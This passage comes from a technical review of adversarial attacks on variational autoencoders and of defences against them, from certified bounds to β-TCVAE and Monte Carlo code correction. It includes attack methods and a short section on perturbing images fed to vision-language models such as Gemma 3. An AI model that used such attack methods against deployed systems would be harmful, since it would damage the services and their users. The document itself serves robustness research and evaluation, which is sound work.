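- Removing the factor $\delta^*$, which leaves a plain sum over layers, weakened the attack on both NVAE and DiffAE, especially on NVAE. Summing over layers is therefore not enough to explain the gain.
- On NVAE, the attack grew stronger as the share of layers in the sum rose from 30% to 100%.
- The latent attacks levelled off earlier than GRILL on NVAE and DiffAE, at lower distortion. One step of either attack required the same amount of computation, so GRILL's advantage doesn't come from more work per step.
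- The gradients of the other attacks clustered tightly around zero, while GRILL's were larger and more widely spread.

The size of the gradients is weak evidence, because multiplying any objective by 1,000 makes its gradients 1,000 times as large without improving their direction. The shape of their distribution is more informative, because rescaling doesn't change it. GRILL's gradients had lower kurtosis, a measure of how much a distribution combines a sharp peak with rare extreme values.

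Universal attacks also measure a narrower kind of robustness than most testers want to measure. A change computed for one image can exploit that image's particular weaknesses, so it should do at least as much damage as a universal change of the same size. The evidence for attacks on individual images consists of examples from NVAE and DiffAE, some at budgets of 0.03 and 0.08. GRILL visibly distorted the reconstructions in these examples, while the latent attacks often had no noticeable effect. The examples show that GRILL can find changes that the latent attacks missed, but not how often it does.

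### Attacks that ignore the defence

A defence can also look effective because the attack wasn't designed to overcome it. The resampling defence in the GRILL experiments comes from *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022). In their main tests, the attacker computes the altered image on the undefended model, and the defender then corrects the image's code. They consider this reasonable because the defence uses the decoder, which an attacker may not have. Someone testing their own model has the decoder, so this reasoning doesn't apply to a white-box test.

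Kuzina and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which included the defence in its objective, and found it much harder to construct. That could mean the defence works, but it also has features that tend to spoil gradients. The defence repeats its correction many times, draws random numbers each time, and accepts or rejects each new code with a yes-or-no decision. Kuzina and colleagues used only projected gradient descent and left stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

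GRILL is such an attack. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues included the defence in the objectives of both GRILL and the strongest alternative. GRILL caused up to about twice as much distortion on NVAE, so the results from the ordinary adaptive attack had clearly understated the possible damage.

Adaptive attacks still caused less distortion overall than attacks on undefended models, so these results don't show that the defence is useless. The percentages compare one attack with another, so if the defence had cut the distortion from 50 to 10 under the ordinary attack, a gain of 102% would raise it only to about 20. The researchers also chose the alternative attack for its strength on undefended models, and a different one might have done better against the defence. On MAE, where GRILL had no advantage, they say that the defence is less effective because the model's codes aren't random.

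### Preliminary results on vision-language models

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also applied GRILL to Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, two models that answer questions about images. They treated the scores for the next word as the output and the models' internal activations as the latent codes. On 300 images, GRILL changed the meaning of Gemma 3's answers more than five other attacks did, including the Feature Disruptive Attack, according to an automatic comparison of the answers before and after each attack. For Qwen 2.5 they give only examples, and they describe the results on both models as preliminary evidence.

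The budgets for Gemma 3 ran from 0.0005 to 0.0009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest budget is less than a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image file, so saving the altered image in that format would restore the original. The results therefore show how sensitive the model is to unrounded inputs, but they don't demonstrate an attack that someone could carry out by sending a picture. GRILL's advantage shrank at larger budgets, where the other attacks caused comparable damage. Each step of GRILL on Gemma 3 also took about 2.6 times as much computation as a step of the Feature Disruptive Attack.

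### Judging a claim of robustness

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a failing search:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- Random changes succeed where the gradient search fails.
- A much larger budget does not increase success.
- An attack with no budget at all still fails on some images.

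The last of these is easy to apply to a targeted attack on an autoencoder. If the size of the perturbation is unlimited, the attacker can replace the source image with the target, and the autoencoder will output the target's reconstruction. An optimiser that does worse than this has failed to find a solution that the tester already knows.

The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a model is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers now treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs don't cover every case. Their warning concerns defences that add random noise to a network, and a VAE that samples its codes contains similar randomness.

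A convincing evaluation of an autoencoder should therefore include at least the following:

1. Run latent, output and combined objectives from several random starting points, and keep the most damaging result for each image.
2. Raise the budget until the attack succeeds, and investigate any range in which a larger budget does no more damage.
3. If the model samples its codes, average the gradient over enough draws that doubling their number no longer changes the result, then measure the damage on new draws.
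4. If the model has a defence, include all of it in the attack's objective, and replace any step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing that gradient.

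## Proving bounds on how far a reconstruction can move

A proof can give a maximum for the damage that a small change can do, whereas an attack gives only a minimum. For a classifier, the usual guarantee is that the label stays the same for every change smaller than some radius. A VAE needs a different kind of guarantee because its reconstruction changes gradually and varies with the random draw. Since a draw from a normal distribution can fall any distance from the mean, the guarantee needs both a distance and a probability.

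### A margin for random reconstructions

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, call a model $r$-robust to a change $d$ if

$$P\big(\lVert f(x+d) - f(x)\rVert_2 \le r\big) > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $f(x)$ is the random output for the image $x$ and the two outputs use independent draws. The tester chooses $r$, a distance between reconstructions. The margin at $x$ is the largest radius $R$ such that the model is $r$-robust to every change with an L2 norm below $R$.

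A threshold of one half is lenient because a model could pass even if 49% of its reconstructions moved too far, and an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may need only one of those. Camuto and colleagues note that a tester can require a higher probability. The definition also doesn't measure how good the reconstructions are. A model that returned the same grey picture for every input would have an unlimited margin, so the margin means little without the ordinary reconstruction error.

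### What latent noise does in a linear model

For example, a VAE might encode a single number $x$ as a normally distributed code with mean $ax$ and standard deviation $s$, then decode it by multiplying the code by $b$. If the codes for $x$ and $x + d$ are drawn independently, the reconstruction of $x + d$ minus that of $x$ is normal, with mean $abd$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,bs$.

Let $b = 1$, $s = 0.5$ and $r = 1$. When $abd$ is about 1, the average difference sits at the edge of the permitted range and half the draws fall outside it. The margin is therefore about 1 if the encoder's slope is 1, and about 2 if the slope is 0.5. Keeping both slopes at 1 and changing only the noise gives these margins:

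| Latent standard deviation | Margin |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.44 |
| 1.05 | 0 |

Adding noise to a trained model never increases the margin here. The noise blurs the output, and at a standard deviation of about 1.05 the blur alone changes the output by the full amount allowed.

Noise during training has a different effect, because the slopes adapt to it. Suppose that $s$ stays fixed, that the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the decoder's output variance is also 1. The part of the average VAE loss that depends on the slopes is then proportional to

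$$(1 - ab)^2 + b^2s^2 + \beta a^2.$$

The three terms are the error of the mean reconstruction, the noise that the decoder passes on, and the KL penalty. At the minimum, $ab = 1 - s\sqrt{\beta}$, as long as this is positive. For $\beta = 1$, training with $s = 0.1$ gives an encoder slope of 0.3 and a decoder slope of 3, while training with $s = 0.5$ gives slopes of 0.5 and 1. The margin rises from 1.1 to 2.0 because the combined slope $ab$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but the average reconstruction is then only half the size of the input. With $s = 0.5$ and $\beta = 4$, the best model's output does not depend on its input.

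### The margin for a real encoder

For a VAE, Camuto and colleagues compare a random reconstruction of the altered image with the reconstruction from the original image's mean code, which involves no randomness. In the linear example with both slopes at 1, this raises the noise level at which the margin disappears from 1.05 to 1.48. Their lower bound on the margin is approximately

$$R \ge \frac{\min_j \sigma_j \; \Phi^{-1}(P_0)}{\lVert J\rVert_F}.$$

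Here $P_0$ is the probability that a random reconstruction of the unaltered image lies within $r$ of the image's mean reconstruction, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations (0 for 50%, 1.64 for 95%). $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the mean code with respect to the pixels. Its Frobenius norm $\lVert J\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$.

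The argument runs as follows:

1. Before the attack, a share $P_0$ of the codes decode acceptably. The attacker has to reduce this share to one half.
2. The worst possible decoder would separate acceptable codes from unacceptable ones by a flat boundary, at right angles to the direction in which the code has the least noise. The code would then have to move by $\min_j \sigma_j\,\Phi^{-1}(P_0)$ to reach the threshold.
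3. A small change $d$ to the image moves the mean code by at most $\lVert J\rVert_F\,\lVert d\rVert_2$, so dividing by $\lVert J\rVert_F$ gives a distance in pixels.

The decoder affects the bound only through $P_0$. In the linear example, with both slopes at 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, $P_0$ is 95.4% and the bound is 0.85, fairly close to the true margin of 1.00. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises the bound to 0.99. So although $\sigma$ is in the numerator, extra noise can lower the bound by reducing $P_0$.

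The proof assumes that the coordinates of the code are independent and normal, and that the attack changes their means but not their standard deviations. Camuto and colleagues checked the second assumption with attacks on 25 images per model, and most of the damage came through the mean. The proof also treats the encoder as linear around the image. Many networks are piecewise linear, so this is exact while the change stays within one piece, but adversarial changes usually cross many. The formula is therefore an estimate rather than a guarantee at the size of a real attack.

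A tester also has to choose an $r$ large enough to allow for the model's ordinary variation. The paper's appendix gives a minimum and describes it as necessary, but the derivation shows only that it is sufficient. In the linear example the minimum is 0.71, but any $r$ above 0.34 is large enough.

### Measured margins and the effect of β

To measure margins, Camuto and colleagues use a "maximum damage" attack, an untargeted output attack with a fixed L2 budget. They start with a budget of 10 and lower it until most of the random reconstructions stay within $r$. Across five networks and 25 images, the measured margins rose almost in proportion to the theoretical bound. A weak attack would make the measured margins too large, so they are also estimates.

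The researchers also trained MNIST models with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to the encoder's standard deviation. Larger constants gave larger margins. This doesn't contradict the linear example, because these models had adapted to the noise during training.

Raising $\beta$ also increased the margins across the MNIST dataset. The encoder's variance rose and the norm of its Jacobian fell, and under the bound both changes can increase the margin. Camuto and colleagues prove that the ideal distribution of codes for a given decoder is proportional to $p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta}$, so the image has less influence on the code as $\beta$ grows. For a linear decoder with slope 3, the ideal standard deviation is 0.32 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.73 at $\beta = 10$. They warn that too large a $\beta$ can leave no margin at the chosen $r$ even without an attack.

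### The directions in which an encoder is weak

The Frobenius norm adds up the encoder's sensitivity in all directions, but an attacker needs only the most sensitive one. Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, look for that direction. They define a metric, a rule for measuring distances between images by how far apart the encoder places their codes:

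$$G = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma,$$

where $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ are the Jacobians of the encoder's mean and standard deviation. For a small change $d$, the quantity $d^\top G\,d$ approximates the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of codes, which Willetts and colleagues used as an attack objective.

Suppose an image has two pixels and $G$ has 9 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing the first pixel by 0.1 moves the code by 0.3, while the same change to the second moves it by 0.05. In general, the code moves fastest when the image changes along the eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue, and the rate is the square root of that eigenvalue.

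This also suggests a tighter version of the earlier margin, which divides by the largest rate instead of the Frobenius norm. If ten directions are equally sensitive, with a rate of 1 each, the Frobenius norm is about 3.2, although no single change moves the code at a rate above 1. Dividing by the largest rate would therefore make the guaranteed margin about three times as large, under the same assumptions.

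Khan and Storkey greatly altered the reconstructions of digits, clothing and faces by changing the images in a single step along the weakest direction. They then trained models at 50 values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 10 on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The largest eigenvalue fell as $\beta$ rose, which agrees with Camuto and colleagues' results.

Their comparison of attack strengths is harder to interpret. According to the printed formula, they multiply each step by the eigenvalue, so a step of 0.5 changes the image by 4.5 if the eigenvalue is 9 and by 0.5 if it is 1. Models with a low $\beta$ may therefore look worse partly because their images changed more. This scaling also means that the quoted step sizes, 0.52 and 0.74, are not perturbation budgets.

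Khan and Storkey propose a second score, the entropy of the eigenvalues, and interpret a high value as a sign that a few directions dominate. But for eigenvalues that sum to 1, entropy is highest when they are all equal, meaning no direction dominates. The printed formula doesn't rescale them to sum to 1, so the score also depends on their overall size. The largest eigenvalue is easier to interpret.

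None of this certifies a bound, because $G$ describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one image. The main experiments also leave the decoder out of the metric, so a direction that moves the code quickly may not change the reconstructed image much. The eigenvector still gives a tester a useful starting point for a longer search, in place of a random change.

### Certificates from Lipschitz bounds

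A function has Lipschitz constant $M$ if two outputs are never further apart than $M$ times the distance between their inputs. If the encoder's mean has constant 0.5 and the decoder has constant 4, an input change of 1 moves the mean code by at most 0.5 and its reconstruction by at most 2. Lipschitz bounds hold for input changes of any size, unlike a bound based on the Jacobian at one image.

*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* describes how to train a VAE with Lipschitz constants chosen in advance. The method keeps each weight matrix orthonormal, so that no layer stretches its input, and multiplies each layer's output by a fixed factor. For a three-layer network with a constant of 5, the factor is 1.71, the cube root of 5. Replacing negative values with zero, as is usual, would limit what such a network can learn, so the method sorts the activations within small groups, which preserves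 their size.

If the latent standard deviations $\sigma$ are also fixed in advance, the margin for every input is at least

$$R \ge \frac{1}{L_E}\sqrt{(1-p)\left(\frac{r}{L_D}\right)^2 - 4\lVert\sigma\rVert_2^2},$$

where $L_E$ and $L_D$ are the constants of the encoder and decoder, and $p$ is the required probability that the reconstruction moves by no more than $r$. There is also a version for noise levels that depend on the image. Its printed formula leaves out the square on the norm of $\sigma$, which the derivation includes.

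The MNIST experiments use $r = 8$ and $p = 0.5$. For a noise norm of 0.1, the formula guarantees a radius of about 0.22 when both constants are 5, and about 0.05 when both are 10. A change of norm 0.22 spread evenly over an MNIST image shifts each pixel by two steps out of 255. The same paper's example attacks have norms of up to 3, about 13 times as large, and Kos and colleagues' latent attacks on MNIST also averaged about 3.

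The output is also allowed to move far. A white stroke covering 50 pixels is only 7.1 from a blank image, so with $r = 8$ a thin digit could disappear without violating the guarantee. For an input change of 3, constants of 5 and 5 guarantee only that the mean reconstruction moves by at most 75. That limit is useless because two MNIST images can't be more than 28 apart.

Measured margins were larger than the certified ones and, on average, larger than an ordinary VAE's, so the training helps more than the certified margins guarantee. Much of the gap between measured and certified margins probably arises because multiplying the encoder's and decoder's constants assumes that the encoder's most sensitive direction always maps onto the decoder's.

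The useful Lipschitz constants were between about 5 and 10. Smaller ones damaged the reconstructions too much, and larger ones gave about the same robustness as an ordinary VAE. Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) measured this damage on CIFAR-10 in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*. The mean squared error on unaltered images was 0.0041 for an ordinary VAE, and 0.0083 and 0.0112 for Lipschitz VAEs trained for two budgets.

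### Following boxes of codes through the decoder

Xu and colleagues propose a method called CIVET, which avoids fixed constants and fixed noise. It calculates the bound during training like this:

1. Represent all permitted versions of an image as a box, with a lowest and highest value for each pixel.
2. Pass the box through the encoder by interval arithmetic, which gives a range for each mean and standard deviation of the code.
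3. Find a box of codes that contains a random code with at least a chosen probability, whichever permitted image the attacker picks.
4. Pass that box through the decoder and calculate the largest possible error.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce that error.

Suppose one coordinate's mean can lie anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2 and its standard deviation is at most 0.1. An interval from −0.36 to 0.36 then contains the coordinate at least 95% of the time. For a code with 32 coordinates, each coordinate must fall within its interval 99.84% of the time for all of them to do so 95% of the time, and the interval widens to about ±0.49.

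The table shows mean squared errors averaged over the test images. A separate verification method computed the certified values, which hold for 95% of random draws. The attack column gives the worse of the results from a latent attack and a maximum damage attack.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Certified maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
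| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0760 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Lipschitz | 0.0112 | 0.0252 | 0.0267 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

For the adversarially trained MNIST model, the true worst case could be between 0.0102 and 0.0648. For CIVET the range is 0.0078 to 0.0089, so a stronger attack could increase the error only slightly. At all three budgets tested, CIVET's certified maximum was also below the error that attacks had already caused in the adversarially trained model, so its advantage over that model can't be due to a weak attack. The results against Lipschitz VAEs were more mixed. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the Lipschitz model had a slightly lower certified maximum, 0.0486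 against 0.0507.

The errors measure the difference between the reconstruction and the image itself, so a model that returned the same grey picture for everything would have large errors. The certified value of 0.0089 corresponds to a typical L2 distance of 2.6, much less than the distance of 8 that the Lipschitz experiments allowed.

The input budgets are harder to compare because they use different norms. On MNIST, changing every pixel by the full L-infinity budget of 0.1 gives an L2 change of 2.8. This budget is clearly large enough for a harmful attack, since the ordinary VAE's error rose 38-fold.

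These guarantees apply to small models, with three convolutional layers and one linear layer in both the encoder and the decoder. On CIFAR-10, CIVET took 296 minutes to train, compared with 45 minutes for an ordinary VAE. A faster version took 86 minutes, but its certified error rose to 0.0219. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* uses the same budget of 8/255 to adversarially train Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, on images with 64 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's. That training provides no certificate, and Xu and colleagues' experiments don't establish whether interval bounds would remain useful on an autoencoder of that size.

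## Making a variational autoencoder harder to attack

Certified training has so far worked only on small models. Other defences for VAEs have no guarantee, so the evidence for them depends on how strong the attacks used to test them were. Some defences add a penalty to the training loss, some train the model on altered images or codes, and one corrects each code before decoding it, without changing the trained model.

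It also matters whether the attacker knew of the defence. If the defence is part of training, any white-box attack on the finished model accounts for it, because its effect is in the weights. But the attacker has to deliberately include in the attack any correction added after training.

### Gaps between codes

A VAE is easy to attack if a small change to the image changes the code a lot, or if a small change to the code greatly changes the reconstruction. Willetts and colleagues explain how both can happen when the encoder adds almost no noise. Each training image then has its own tiny region of codes, and the decoder can act like a lookup table in which neighbouring codes produce unrelated images. Training doesn't constrain the decoder's output for codes between these regions, because the decoder never receives those codes during training.

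Adding more noise to the codes closes the gaps between them. If the codes of two images overlap, the decoder sometimes receives the same code for both and has to output a compromise between the two images. The reconstruction error is then lowest when similar images have neighbouring codes. Raising $\beta$ in a β-VAE produces this overlap, but the codes then carry less information about the images.

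### Penalising total correlation

The total-correlation penalty aims for the same overlap at a lower cost. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes across the whole training set, which is the average of $q(z|x)$ over all training images. Its total correlation is

$$\text{TC} = \text{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

where $q(z_j)$ is the distribution of coordinate $j$ alone. The total correlation is zero if the coordinates are independent and positive otherwise.

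Suppose half the codes are at (−1, −1) and half at (1, 1). Each coordinate is −1 or 1 equally often, so if the coordinates were independent, a quarter of the codes would be at each corner of a square. The total correlation is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The penalty fills gaps because the encoder can lower the total correlation only by placing codes at the two empty corners.

The average KL term of an ordinary VAE is the sum of the total correlation, the information that the code carries about the image, and the divergence of each coordinate from the prior. A β-VAE multiplies all three terms by $\beta$. The β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation, so raising $\beta$ doesn't directly increase the penalty on the information the code carries.

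The penalty can't remove every gap, because codes spread equally over the four corners have a total correlation of zero even though the space between the corners is empty. The case for the penalty therefore depends partly on measurements. On CelebA with $\beta = 10$, Willetts and colleagues found that the encoder's standard deviations levelled off in a β-VAE but rose above that level in a β-TCVAE. Larger standard deviations give more overlap.

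Reconstructions still get worse as $\beta$ rises, though less than in a β-VAE. The penalty also needs large training batches, because the model has to estimate $q(z)$ from the images in each batch. With small batches it behaves much like the β-VAE's penalty. Willetts and colleagues used batches of 1,024.

They tested the β-TCVAE with targeted latent attacks on simple shapes, pictures of chairs and computer-generated faces, using 50 settings of the penalty on the change to the image. On all three datasets, the attack's final loss was much higher when $\beta$ was above 1, which means the attack ended farther from its goal. In many cases the loss fell again when $\beta$ was too large.

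In one example, the attacker alters a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman to make the model reconstruct the editor Anna Wintour. The ordinary VAE's output looks substantially like Wintour. The β-TCVAE's output doesn't look like her, but it is also a poor reconstruction of Jackman. The defence would pass a test that measures only the distance to the target, even though the attack badly degraded the reconstruction.

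### Seatbelt-VAE

Willetts and colleagues then looked for a model that resists attack without losing as much detail. Hierarchical VAEs usually reconstruct images better because they use several layers of latent variables, $z^1$ to $z^L$. In the simplest kind, each layer determines the distribution of the layer below it, and the decoder's only input is the lowest layer, $z^1$. Adding the total-correlation penalty to such a model didn't make it more robust. They suggest that an attacker can ignore the upper layers, since manipulating $z^1$ is enough to control the picture.

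In their Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder therefore reads all the layers:

$$p(x, z^1, \dots, z^L) = p(x|z^1, \dots, z^L)\; p(z^L) \prod_{i=1}^{L-1} p(z^i|z^{i+1}).$$

Training minimises the usual VAE loss plus $(\beta - 1)$ times the total correlation of the top layer, $z^L$. With only one layer, this is the β-TCVAE.

To attack a model with several layers of codes, Willetts and colleagues minimised the sum of the distances between the altered image's codes and the target's codes at every layer. This was slightly more effective than attacking only the top or the bottom layer. They also ran output attacks and latent attacks with the Wasserstein distance. The Seatbelt-VAE resisted all three kinds of attack better than single-layer models did.

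On images of chairs and faces, the final loss of the KL attack grew by a factor of about 10 million as $\beta$ and the number of layers rose to the largest values tested. That figure exaggerates the protection, because when the target's distribution of codes is narrow, the KL divergence can grow enormously without a matching change in the picture. The negative log-likelihood of the target image given the attacked code, which is a more direct measure of the change in the picture, only about doubled.

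The likelihood has a weakness too, because a model that reconstructs the target badly will give it a low likelihood even if the attack works perfectly. Willetts and colleagues checked for this in β-TCVAEs. Under latent attacks, the distance from the target grew faster with $\beta$ than the ordinary reconstruction error did, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain the result. Under output attacks, the difference was much less clear, so the evidence for robustness to those attacks is weaker.

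Their tests on classifiers avoid this problem. They trained small networks to classify images from their codes, then used a latent attack to move each image's code towards that of an image from another class. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 72 | 15 | 57 | 16 |
| β-TCVAE | 69 | 46 | 49 | 26 |
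| Seatbelt-VAE | 78 | 57 | 48 | 39 |

On SVHN, the penalty alone accounts for most of the improvement under attack. It lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but adding the hierarchy raises that accuracy above the ordinary VAE's. On CIFAR-10, the hierarchy adds more robustness than the penalty does, but accuracy on unaltered images stays 9 points below the ordinary VAE's.

These attacks used a single weight, $\lambda = 1$, for the penalty on the change to the image, which may have limited them more on some models than on others. They also did not take the classifier into account, and an attack that directly targeted its output might do more damage.

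### Does disentangling make a model robust?

Researchers developed the total-correlation penalty to produce disentangled codes, in which each coordinate tracks a separate property of the image, such as the rotation of a face. Willetts and colleagues attribute the penalty's protection against attacks to smoother, noisier codes, and don't claim that disentangling itself protects a model. When they plotted a standard disentanglement score against the attack loss for many β-TCVAEs, they found no simple relation.

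Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*. They simulated telescope images of galaxies, each 33 by 33 pixels and defined by five known quantities, including the galaxy's brightness and radius. They compared a β-VAE with two models that receive some of these quantities during training. One, IDVAE, learns a distribution of codes from the known quantities and uses it when learning to encode the images. The other, their own Aux-VAE, ties one coordinate of the code to each known quantity and leaves the remaining coordinates to represent everything else.

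Ganguli and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method. The β-VAE was the most vulnerable, which they attribute to its lack of proper disentanglement. It scored 0.48 out of 1 on their own measure of disentanglement. When given all five quantities, IDVAE scored 0.65 and Aux-VAE 0.88.

Another of their results counts against this explanation. When they supplied mainly the less important quantities and left out the radius and shape, both IDVAE and Aux-VAE did relatively poorly under attack, even though Aux-VAE still scored 0.81 for disentanglement, far above the β-VAE. Including the relevant information seems to have mattered more than separating the coordinates. Training a code to track a galaxy's radius may make it less sensitive to pixel changes that don't affect the radius, whether or not the other coordinates are disentangled.

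The attack was also weak, since it used a single gradient step, which Kos and colleagues had found ineffective against VAEs. A longer search might change the ranking. The comparison included neither an ordinary VAE nor a β-TCVAE, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a stronger penalty helps. A β-VAE could be more robust than an ordinary VAE and still less robust than a model trained with extra information.

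The results of Kuzina and colleagues, who did test a β-TCVAE against an ordinary VAE, challenge Willetts and colleagues more directly. They measured how similar the altered image's reconstruction was to the original image's, on a scale where 1 means identical. With an L-infinity budget of 0.2, the β-TCVAE raised the score from 0.36 to 0.46 on MNIST and from 0.19 to 0.23 on a version of MNIST with coloured digits, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.42 on FashionMNIST. They had chosen the most robust of three values of $\beta$ for each test, so a poor choice among the three doesn't explain the small gains.

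| Study | Attack on the image | Pictures | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willetts and colleagues | Targeted, long search | Shapes, chairs, faces | Distance from the target | The TC penalty helps |
| Kuzina and colleagues | Untargeted, 50 steps | Digits, clothing | Similarity to the original reconstruction | No consistent gain from the TC penalty |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Untargeted, one step | Simulated galaxies | Similarity of input and reconstruction | Extra information helps |

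The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks may explain much of the disagreement about the penalty. When the attack tried to turn Jackman into Wintour, the β-TCVAE produced a picture that resembled neither. That result would score well on distance from the target but badly on similarity to the original. The penalty therefore looks more useful against an attacker who wants a particular picture than against one who wants to spoil the original. None of these experiments shows that a higher disentanglement score makes a model safer.

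### Training on altered images and on the model's own output

Cemgil and colleagues (2019) proposed a more direct defence, smooth encoders, which penalises large changes in the encoder's output when the input changes slightly. During training, they use projected gradient descent to search for the altered image whose distribution of codes is furthest from the original's in Wasserstein distance, and the training loss penalises that distance. This is the VAE counterpart of the FARE method for CLIP.

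The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder (AVAE), proposed in 2020, doesn't need to search for altered images during training. When an ordinary VAE encodes its own reconstruction of an image, the resulting code may be quite different from the one that produced the reconstruction. AVAE trains the encoder to be self-consistent, meaning that encoding a decoded image returns approximately the same code.

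Self-consistency doesn't guarantee robustness. For example, a decoder might turn a code $z$ into a two-pixel image $(z, 0)$, while the encoder computes $x_1 + 100x_2$. This encoder recovers every code exactly from the decoder's images, but changing the second pixel by 0.01 moves the code by 1. The consistency requirement doesn't constrain the encoder on images the decoder never produces, and an attacked image may well be one of them. Adding noise to the decoded images during training would penalize such an encoder.

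Kuzina and colleagues quote results for both methods on coloured digits, where the attacker tries to fool a classifier that reads the code. The table gives the percentage of digits that the classifier still got right. The numbers after the smooth encoders' names appear to be their training budgets.

| Model | Unaltered | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| β-VAE | 88 | 8 | 5 |
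| Smooth encoder, 0.1 | 94 | 89 | 2 |
| Smooth encoder, 0.2 | 95 | 92 | 87 |
| AVAE | 97 | 88 | 55 |

Both methods protected the classifier far better than raising $\beta$ did. The smooth encoder marked 0.1 lost all its protection when the attacker's budget doubled, while AVAE's protection declined more gradually. Tests should therefore always include budgets larger than the one used in training.

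The loss in reconstruction quality is uncertain. The quoted reconstruction errors for Cemgil and colleagues' models are around 1,370, compared with 261 for the ordinary VAE that Kuzina and colleagues trained. Kuzina and colleagues suspect a mistake in the original figures and had contacted the researchers about it. The two groups' models and evaluation procedures may also differ, so the gaps in accuracy are only approximate, though such differences probably don't fully explain gaps this large.

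### Training on altered codes

Lu and Chen trained a VAE to resist changes to the code instead of the image. After each ordinary training step, they search for a small change to the code that alters the reconstruction as much as possible. They then adjust only the decoder, training it to reproduce the original image from the changed code.

This defends against a different attacker from the one Kos and colleagues consider. Lu and Chen's attacker interferes with a code on its way from sender to receiver, and so can move it in any direction. Kos and colleagues' attacker can alter only the image, before the sender encodes it, and so can reach only the codes that the encoder assigns to permitted images, though these may still be far from the original code.

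Training only the decoder can't stop a latent attack that gives the altered image exactly the target's code, because any decoder that reconstructs the target properly will then output the target. Such training can at best limit the damage from attacks that move the code a short distance.

Lu and Chen trained a model with changes to the code of up to 0.05 and tested it with attacks that tried to turn the output black. The model did significantly better than the ordinary one as measured by LPIPS, a similarity measure. On SSIM, another similarity measure, it did better against small changes but worse against large ones. They didn't test it against altered images.

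They also report that a larger total-correlation penalty makes a VAE slightly less robust to altered codes. On MNIST, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 50 lowered their robustness scores by 14% with LPIPS and 12% with SSIM. This is consistent with the benefit that Willetts and colleagues found, because a VAE can become less robust to altered codes without becoming less robust to altered images. Suppose that an encoder halves all its codes and the decoder doubles them. Every image has the same reconstruction as before, so attacks on the image work as well as they did. But the decoder now also doubles any change made directly to the code. A VAE's prior discourages such rescaling but doesn't rule it out, so a tester who attacks codes directly should report the size of the change relative to the typical spread of the codes.

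### Correcting the code with Monte Carlo sampling

Kuzina and colleagues' defence requires no retraining. A VAE's encoder only approximates the true posterior, which is the distribution of codes that the decoder and the prior imply for a given image:

$$p(z|x) \propto p(x|z)\,p(z).$$

An attack exploits the encoder. The true posterior doesn't depend on the encoder, so a small change to the image should affect the true posterior much less than the encoder's output.

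The altered image still looks like the original, so a code that decodes to something like the original explains it far better than the attacked code does. Suppose that the altered image is at a squared distance of 10 from the picture that the original code produces, and 100 from the picture that the attacked code produces. If the decoder's pixel variance is 1, the log-likelihoods of the two codes differ by $(100 - 10)/2 = 45$. If the prior favours neither code, the original code is about $10^{19}$ times as probable as the attacked code under the true posterior.

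The defence uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing samples from a distribution known only up to a constant. It treats the code as the position of a moving particle with a random momentum $m$ and total energy

$$H(z, m) = -\log p(x_{\text{adv}}|z) - \log p(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m\rVert_2^2.$$

The correction works as follows:

1. Encode the altered image and draw a code from the resulting distribution.
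2. Draw a random momentum from a standard normal distribution.
3. Move the code in several small steps. The gradient of the log-probability changes the momentum, and the momentum moves the code.
4. Accept the new code with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}})$. Otherwise keep the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2, often hundreds of times, then decode the final code or pass it to a classifier.

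In the paper's printed formula for the energy, the momentum term has a minus sign. An implementation needs a plus sign, because a minus sign makes the small steps lead towards less probable codes.

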